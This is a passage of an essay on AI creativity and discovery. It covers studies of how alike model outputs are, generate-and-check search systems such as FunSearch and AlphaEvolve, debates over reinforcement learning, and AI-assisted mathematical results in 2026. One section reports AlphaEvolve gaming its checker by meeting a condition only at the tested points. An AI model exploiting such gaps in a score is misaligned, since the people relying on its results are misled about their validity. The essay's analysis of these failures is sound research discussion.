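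For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified several earlier papers behind each of 11,683 published papers, then gave those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea. Only 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47–64% of the models' ideas. Combining existing methods was the main contribution of 5% of the human ideas and 23–39% of the models'. Models now seem to rely too much on combination, the form of creativity that Boden had thought hardest for machines. The set-up probably exaggerates this, because giving a model a handful of papers and asking for gaps across them encourages it to connect them.

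### Do all models say the same thing?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of homogeneity, the tendency of outputs to resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, put them to more than 70 models, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into a vector and compared the vectors. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of them said time is a river.

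Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept these measurements but dispute what they mean. The original study compared its pairs with answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs were above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still unusually similar, but less so than the first comparison suggested.

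Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues never asked people the same questions. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that constantly uses the image might be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI and dropped them. Even so, 80.5% of the answers from the 15 newer models they tested compared time to a river.

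*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes several other studies that do compare AI writing with human writing, and their results favour the hivemind side. One compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones and found that the GPT poems kept to rhyme, four-line stanzas and a narrow vocabulary. Another found that plot elements recur from one AI story to the next, whereas people rarely recreate one another's plots. Together with the "ocean" result, these findings make it hard to attribute all the sameness to human habit.

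Answers from different companies' models may be becoming more similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared the answers of models from different companies. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They took one answer per prompt from each model and compared whole lists of uses, so part of the change could come from models adopting the same length and layout.

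Models are still far from interchangeable. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could each name the laboratory behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Models could be this easy to tell apart and still be short of ideas, just as readers can tell two novelists apart by their prose even if both always write about divorce.

### Where the sameness comes from

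Models repeat phrases partly because of how they choose words. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors the likeliest next tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 turns them into about 78%, 20% and 2%, and 2 turns them into about 47%, 33% and 19%. Many set-ups also discard the least likely words. Low temperatures and discarded words explain some repetition, but a model that samples faithfully should repeat a phrase about as often as people write it.

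Training on human preferences can make a model's writing even more predictable. Suppose 60% of raters like a gentle metaphor about a river and 40% like a strange one about a glacier. A model that mirrored their tastes would write about the glacier 40% of the time, but training that strengthens whichever answer scores higher on average would push the model to write about the river every time. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests models at successive stages of training by having them write very short stories. The later training made their writing more predictable but hardly changed which stories they chose when they acted as judges. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the same kind of training makes answers more appropriate and less novel.

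Models from different companies also agree, which preference training within one company doesn't explain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share sources of training data, or that some have learned from text that other models wrote. They could not test this because developers keep training details private. Patel and colleagues note that outsiders also cannot see connections through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers.

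### Attempts to get more variety

The simplest way to get more varied output is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4's scores on the word task and reduced repetition. It also widened the range of meaning in synopses and very short stories, but not in haiku. Too high a temperature produces nonsense. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which allows a higher temperature by discarding words that are much less likely than the most likely one, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods.

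They tried rewording the request instead. One version told the model to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose another. Another asked it to write as a poet known for startling images. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Much of the extra variety may therefore be in the wording rather than in the ideas. Si and colleagues found similar repetition in research ideas. They showed the model the titles of everything it had already proposed and told it to avoid repeats, yet only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic (5%) remained after they removed near-duplicates.

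Giving each copy of a model a different starting point produces more varied ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 13% and 19% for variety when Zhong and colleagues told it only which field it worked in. When each copy had an assigned topic and could see other copies' proposals, the model scored between 52% and 63%, while human papers scored between 84% and 88%. But the more varied proposals were hardly any closer to what people went on to do, which suggests that a model can cover more of a field without getting better at finding the promising parts.

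### What the tests reward

People who think models are already original can say that models passed the tests psychologists use on people, that blind reviewers called the models' research ideas more novel than experts', and that many readers prefer the models' prose. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human judges, reading blind, found stories by people and by AI largely indistinguishable in quality. The judges rated the AI stories higher on two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration. A critic who now rejects these tests should explain why they were good enough for people.

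Zhuo and colleagues note that divergent-thinking scores predict creative achievement in people. When a person lists unrelated words, the list is a sign of wide knowledge and flexible thinking, which are also useful for real work. A program can produce a similar list by picking words at random, so the score loses its predictive value when it no longer reflects those abilities. Chollet makes the same kind of argument against judging intelligence by skill at games.

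In two studies, AI judges of research ideas disagreed with human experts. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from recent computer science papers and had models propose alternatives from the same background. AI judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and preferred them to the real ones, but human experts preferred the real ones and found many of the models' questions too narrow or too close to a single source. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons from active researchers, also found that 14 AI judges persistently disagreed with them, especially on feasibility. A developer who used such judges as a substitute for a checker would be training models toward preferences that differ from those of researchers.

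Human judges also disagree with one another. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers agreed moderately about quality, and general readers hardly agreed at all. Which group's judgment matters depends on the task. A publisher of holiday fiction needs to please general readers, which prompted models were doing by 2025, while a literary prize depends on trained readers. According to the same summary of literary studies that described the poems, professional writers applied a set of creativity tests in 2024 and found that AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many as stories by successful authors.

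I don't think the tests reward only unusual words, because readers who choose a passage blind are responding to more than that. But a task that requires novelty needs a result that is new compared with everything else people are reading, including the model's other answers, and the tests don't measure this. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 123 of the 750 answers compared time to a pickpocket. An editor who received all 123 would reject most of them, even though a reader who saw only one might admire the image.

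## How search with a checker finds new results

In mathematics and programming, software can often reject bad ideas, whereas an editor has to read an unoriginal story to turn it down. A system that produces a thousand bad ideas for every good one may therefore still be useful in those fields. This bears on the premise that no part of an AI system can go beyond imitation. A language model's next guess may well resemble its training text, but the software around the model can test the guess, keep it if it works and prompt the model for a variation on it.

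### Propose, test, keep, repeat

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, is a clear example of generate-and-check search. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. *Propose.* FunSearch shows a language model two earlier programs, the worse one first, and the model writes a third.
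2. *Test.* An evaluator, which the user wrote beforehand, runs the new program and gives it a score.
3. *Keep.* FunSearch throws away programs that crash, run too long or give invalid answers, and stores the rest with their scores.
4. *Reseed.* The next round starts from stored programs, and high-scoring and short ones have the best chance of selection. The store consists of separate "islands", so that one lucky early program can't take over. From time to time FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each from a copy of a top program on a surviving one.

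The loop works partly because it can test so many proposals. Suppose one proposal in a million is a valid new result. The chance that three million independent proposals all fail is (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the search has about a 95% chance of success. FunSearch typically ran its tests on 150 processors. If each test took a minute, those processors would finish three million in two weeks. A person who needed ten minutes for each would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work.

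Saving the proposals that pass the checker can matter even more. Suppose an improvement needs five changes in sequence, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of proposing each one. It would propose all five at once only one time in 10 billion. But if each change raises the score, the search can save the first, then look for the second, and so on, which takes about 500 proposals on average. A change that helps only when the other four are already in place doesn't raise the score by itself, so the score gives no basis for keeping it.

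The checker also has to be extremely reliable. If only three of three million proposals are good, a checker that wrongly passes one bad proposal in 10,000 will pass about 300 bad ones along with the three good ones.

### From blind variation to move 37

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that human creativity works in much the same way, by "blind variation and selective retention". People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do. The book *Without Miracles* quotes his view that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements", but concedes that some statements of the theory are true by definition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* equates this process with Karl Popper's trial and error and the "generate and test" of AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

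Psychologists still disagree about how blind the variation is. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, tries to settle this by describing each idea with three quantities: how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. A language model's choice of sensible changes to a program is far from blind, but the model usually can't predict which of them will beat the record. The test provides that information, which need not come from the training data.

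The most famous result of such a search came from the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, then played against versions of itself, using reinforcement learning to favor the choices that won. It looked ahead using one network that suggested moves and another that predicted the winner. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using its move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. The move went against centuries of accepted wisdom and helped win the game, and Lee said that AlphaGo was surely creative. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, had the same odds.

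According to AI Pulse, the developers of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, gave it only the rules, and it began with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. It went on to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, winning 100 games to none. A sceptic could say that AlphaGo merely extended a human style, because it had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples to be confined to, so neither that objection nor the first premise of the argument applies to it. But Go suits this method unusually well, because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and every game has an undisputed winner.

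### Searching for programs

FunSearch applied the same approach to open mathematical problems, including one about cap sets. In two dimensions, a cap set is a collection of points (*a*, *b*), with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to (0, 0) when sums are replaced by their remainders after division by 3. The largest has four of the nine possible points, for example (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try them all.

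FunSearch found a cap set, a set with no three points in a line, of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Any two points determine the third that would complete a line, so a computer can check the set by going through its 130,816 pairs and making sure that the third point is missing each time. The language model wrote a rule that gives every point a priority, and a fixed program written by people added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did no extra training on the problem, and needed around a million samples from a fairly small model. Since the set beat the record, the model can't simply have recalled it from published work.

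The answer was also a short program that people could read. In a related problem, the team noticed that the winning program treated certain coordinates symmetrically, and they used this symmetry to find better constructions than the search had found.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code and needs thousands of proposals rather than millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve reached the program that found the new method through 15 successive changes, so the search depended heavily on keeping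 partial improvements.

Saving one multiplication helps because the method also works on grids whose entries are themselves grids. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 grids takes five levels, which means 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, compared with 282 million for 49⁵. But Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that the method needs complex numbers even when the original grids contain none. Since multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, the saving can disappear in everyday use. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was also unsure whether mathematicians would care much about some of the other records. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous best. He called the range of problems it could address "remarkably narrow".

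Davis complained that the first paper described only the successes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) covers 67 problems, including the failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It did much better when a specialist wrote the instructions. In one experiment it had to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, a type of point set, in a plane of *q*² points. On its own, it found sets of about *q*² − *q* log *q* points. When the team told it that about *q*² − *q*^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it soon got close to that size and eventually reached it. For *q* = 10,000, the first result leaves out roughly a hundred thousand points and the second leaves out a million. Knowing what size was possible helped a great deal, but nobody has that information for a truly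 open problem.

They also noticed that using only the strongest language model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one. The cheaper model's ideas were generally worse, but they were different, so a search can slow down when models' ideas are too similar, even if every idea is sound.

Overall, they judged that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They were judging a system that ran on Gemini 2.0 models, and a year later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic staff had found with Claude. But even finding constructions of this kind is exploration in Boden's sense, which she thought made up most human invention.

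The method doesn't depend on Google's resources either. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free, open version that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Training during the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model sees better and better examples but is not trained on them. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead kept training the model while it worked on a single problem, a method they call TTT-Discover. They ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for about $500 per problem.

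Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, which is the wrong goal for discovery. A model that scores 10 on every attempt has a far better average than one that scores 100 once in a thousand attempts and 0 otherwise, but only the second can break a record of 50. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is its score and *β* controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. When *β* is large, training depends almost entirely on those attempts.

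One test was to write the fastest program for an operation that AlphaFold uses, on a particular graphics chip. The best human entry in a competition took 1,371 microseconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the search with and without each of its two main parts, always with 25,600 attempts:

| Best running time, in microseconds | Model stays fixed | Model trains during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 5,352 | 5,274 |
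| Attempts build on earlier ones | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Training produced almost no improvement when each attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier attempts accounted for most of the improvement, but only combining it with training beat the human record. These results come from one problem and one run of each version, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

TTT-Discover also improved the best known bound on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question from 1955 about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal halves. The best human bound was 0.380927, AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, a gain 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Even with no further training, the same model reached 0.380906 in 25,600 separate attempts, which also beat AlphaEvolve. TTT-Discover set no new record on three other tasks. It fell just short on a mathematical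 inequality, matched the best known ways of packing circles into a square, and did not beat the top human entry in a second contest for graphics programs.

### New abilities or sharper ones?

TTT-Discover trains a model on one problem. Developers more often train a model on thousands of problems before anyone uses it, using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This training makes right answers more probable, so it raises the one-in-a-million chance that an attempt succeeds. If training improves the odds to one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give the same 95% chance of success, and a person could check them all in 500 hours.

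But the model has to succeed sometimes before training can strengthen anything. With odds of one in a million and 512 attempts per round, it would need about 2,000 rounds to succeed once. Developers can help it reach a first success sooner by starting with easier problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, made up simpler problems related to each target and practised on them first.

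Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training by counting how many problems each could solve within *k* attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

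An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model will solve only the first.

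Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the untrained ones. In support, they found that an untrained model assigned fairly high probability to a trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They also tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, and it did better than its untrained version however many attempts the two were given. So in their experiments imitation expanded what a model could do, and reinforcement learning did not. This weakens the case that reinforcement learning will lead to discoveries, because a model looking for a new result has no stronger model to learn from.

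Most replies have concerned how the training was done. Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and left open whether more training would change the result. In ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, researchers trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported gains that remained even when the untrained model had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting point. In the experiment on data structures described earlier, practice on whole sequences improved skills that practice on single steps had left almost unchanged. In the graphics chip test, 25,600 attempts by the untrained model fell far short of the trained model's result, although that training used a graded score and covered only one problem.

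I think the dispute is partly about words. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even typing at random would produce a correct solution. In that sense every ability is "already present" in every model, so what matters is how many attempts success takes. Raising the chance of success from one in a trillion to one in a thousand only sharpens an ability that was already there, but it makes a practically impossible problem solvable in an afternoon. Their finding is still a warning for anyone running a search, because someone who can make a million attempts wants a model that occasionally does something unusual, and ordinary training may remove the unusual attempts.

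### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the importance of checking into a general rule. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the easier it is to check a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
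- checking takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
- solutions can be ranked, and not only marked right or wrong

A problem that AlphaEvolve worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, meets all five. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to check, so this is weak evidence about how AI would do on other tasks. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable tasks, and a defender can always say that an unsolved problem has no solution. The law is more useful as a prediction about which solvable tasks will be automated first.

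Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for an exam. A task that produces something novel can't have an answer key, because nobody has the answer yet. It needs a checker that can judge an answer without one, such as a proof assistant, a stopwatch or a count of points. A defender of the strong version of the claim can fairly say that novelty itself delays automation here, because it rules out the easiest kind of checker. But the delay should largely disappear wherever the other kind exists, as the weak version predicts.

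A good checker also makes it useful to put more computation into a single problem. Cunningham contrasts his *knowledge-creating* models with *knowledge-sharing* ones, which learn from human judgement, though he regards them as two ends of a range. Extra queries to a knowledge-sharing model soon add little, but a knowledge-creating model can make good use of billions of tokens on one problem, because until the search succeeds, the three-millionth proposal is as valuable as the first. Cunningham expects owners of knowledge-creating models to use the discoveries themselves or license them to partners, because new knowledge is worth more to someone who has it alone. If he is right, outsiders may learn late that AI can do a task.

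### Where the search breaks down

Generate-and-check search needs a score, and much valuable work doesn't have one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their method works only with graded scores, and they leave problems with yes-or-no answers, or with no checker at all, to future work. *CURIO* (2026), a later method that also learns while it searches, used seven problems, all with automatic scorers. Although a proof is either right or wrong, a proof assistant can check each intermediate result separately, which gives the search partial results to build on.

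Slow or expensive tests limit search even when they are perfectly reliable. Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. If each laboratory experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a 95% chance of at least one success would take three million experiments, which would cost $3 billion at $1,000 each. If a better model raised the odds to one in a hundred, 300 experiments would be enough, for $300,000. Better proposals can therefore make up for costly tests, and fields that depend on experiments will gain more from them than from a larger number of proposals. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope, though it could spend about 100 hours of computing on testing one proposal.

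The search will also exploit any gap between the score and what people want. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which their checker tested a condition at a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve could find answers that met the condition at those points but violated it in between. My earlier figure of one false pass in 10,000 is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that errors occur at random, while a search keeps whatever scores well and generates more answers like it.

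A program can also follow the rules and still be less useful than its score suggests. The competition organisers who reviewed TTT-Discover's fast graphics program noted that it stored some numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it might cause errors in full-scale use. TTT-Discover also set a record on a benchmark for cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells. A biologist who reviewed the result warned that better scores on such benchmarks may not lead to new biological insights.

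People therefore still do a large part of the work by writing a good score. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid answers. Both can be true if a first version of the score is quick to write but one that AlphaEvolve can't exploit takes much longer. In that case, the people who decide what to measure are partly responsible for results that go beyond imitation.

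Finally, a search can't keep an idea that the model never proposes. A model gives every idea some probability above zero, but if the odds are one in a trillion, 10,000 machines each testing one proposal a second would need about nine and a half years for a 95% chance of finding it. Partial credit usually improves such odds, but new concepts often earn none. A checker that rewarded only solved problems would have given the definitions in Bessis's preprint no credit until one of them helped to settle a conjecture.

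## What AI has discovered so far, and how new it was

In early 2025, one could still reasonably say that language models had discovered nothing important. By December 2026, AI systems had settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics and hundreds of lesser ones. Nobody had reached these results before, so machines can clearly produce new outputs. The methods varied in how new they were, and it is not clear that any of the results introduced a new concept.

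### Counterexamples and record-breaking objects

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides one unit long give 7 points and 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+*δ*) for any fixed *δ* above zero once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a family of arrangements that breaks this limit. Thomas Bloom had put the conjecture on a list of the ten most important Erdős problems a month earlier.

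In July, Fortune (2026) reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Sometimes another map of the same kind reverses such a map, as (*x* − *y*², *y*) reverses (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, a reversing map exists whenever the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero. Refuting it requires a map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place, and both properties are easy to check. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, so the two-dimensional case remains open.

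Readers can't tell from the answers to these two problems how inventive the search was. Mathematicians who are trying to prove a statement have little reason to look for exceptions, so a few famous problems may have been easier than their reputation suggests.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had found such a blow-up and that a check in Lean had confirmed it. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, which ran on an unreleased model.

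A dispute over credit followed at once. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said their own related work, developed partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, might have influenced the result without attribution. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's private data. The company at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. No evidence shows that this happened. If it did, some of the proof's ideas would not have been new to the model, though the proof would still be new to history.

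AI-assisted searches have also broken records for elliptic curves. Number theorists study the solutions of curves such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 in whole numbers and fractions. Starting from the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5, a fixed rule produces infinitely many others. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce the rest. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the record rank rose from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches found these new curves with an existing technique, which Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

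### Proofs built from existing ideas

The First Proof test consisted of ten research problems whose solutions were new to the models but already known to mathematicians, who had not yet published them. AI systems solved seven, though this is a generous count because it includes every problem that any system solved. With only ten problems, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

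GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which holds that if a network has no link whose removal would cut it in two, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because every edge borders two faces. Scientific American reported that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and got a little more out of methods that people had already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested that nobody had found it before because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

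Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of this on 26 October. Five outside experts accepted it in November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

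The five experts also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). People had set much of the proof's direction in advance, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had chosen the question in 2000 and earlier researchers had supplied a foundation. The AI system still completed an argument that nobody else had, which is a new output and perhaps, in places, a new method.

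### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes thin out at a predictable average rate, and the hypothesis limits how far the true count can differ from the prediction. The zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes, equals zero at infinitely many points in a strip of the complex plane where one coordinate, the real part, lies between 0 and 1. Riemann guessed that all these zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the error in the predicted number of primes up to *X* is at most roughly *X*^*θ*. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the hypothesis limits the error to around 10⁴⁰.

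AI systems came close to proving the hypothesis twice before one succeeded. In August an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at a proof. It failed, but Anthropic reported that it had raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The result drew on decades of earlier research. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches, and that the people involved offered little more than encouragement.

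Anthropic also published a record of a 54-hour session on the hypothesis, in which one copy of Claude coordinated others and did almost no mathematics itself. It sent the other copies written briefs, and in each one it asked for a control case, such as an Epstein zeta function, for which the hypothesis is false. An argument that would also work for the control must contain a mistake, so the system could reject bad ideas with little work, long before it had a proof to check.

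James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American in August that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, and the eventual proof used a different approach. Before that proof, on 6 October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that *θ* is less than 1. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had shown the zeros to lie at most 3/8 from the line at ½, which means *θ* is at most 7/8. In the example above, the error would then be at most around 10⁷⁰. This result is far weaker than the full hypothesis, but the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said that most of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from it.

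Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis to need new concepts, but the AI's proof needed none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, who had pioneered some of its techniques with Radziwiłł, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The result shows that even specialists can misjudge which problems need a new concept.

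Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November and described it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In the early 1940s André Weil had proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, using deep algebraic geometry. Stepanov found a much more elementary proof for some of these curves in 1969. To limit the number *N* of solutions to an equation, he built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, as do its first several derivatives. Each solution is then a zero of some order *m*, which counts as *m* zeros. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so *mN* ≤ *D*. With degree 1,000 and zeros of order 10, for example, there can be at most 100 solutions.

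This method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes, because whole numbers have no obvious derivative. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this difficulty. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full one. From there Claude did most of the inventing. To imitate a zero of high order, the proof strings together theta lifts, which are constructions that carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. Claude suggested a chain about as long as the square root of *X*, so a count of primes up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected that suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

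The timeline in Alpöge's statement starts with a determinant, based on Stepanov's argument, that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, and ends 41 days later. A human specialist chose the analogy, OpenAI's AI work supplied a starting point, and Claude carried the argument into an area the specialist did not know well. Alpöge admits to little mastery of the higher-dimensional symmetrical functions involved, and had to paraphrase Claude's summaries for some of the steps. Alpöge wrote the account in haste and works for Claude's developer, so it is limited evidence of how much the human guidance mattered. However much it mattered, the method is new but clearly builds on earlier ones.

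### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The proof arrived as 17 million lines of Lean code. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that independent checks confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without changing a definition or exploiting a flaw in the software. According to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge later conceded that the code was full of rubbish, though it passes the checks, and that a much-repeated figure of 250,000 pages for the written version had been a joke.

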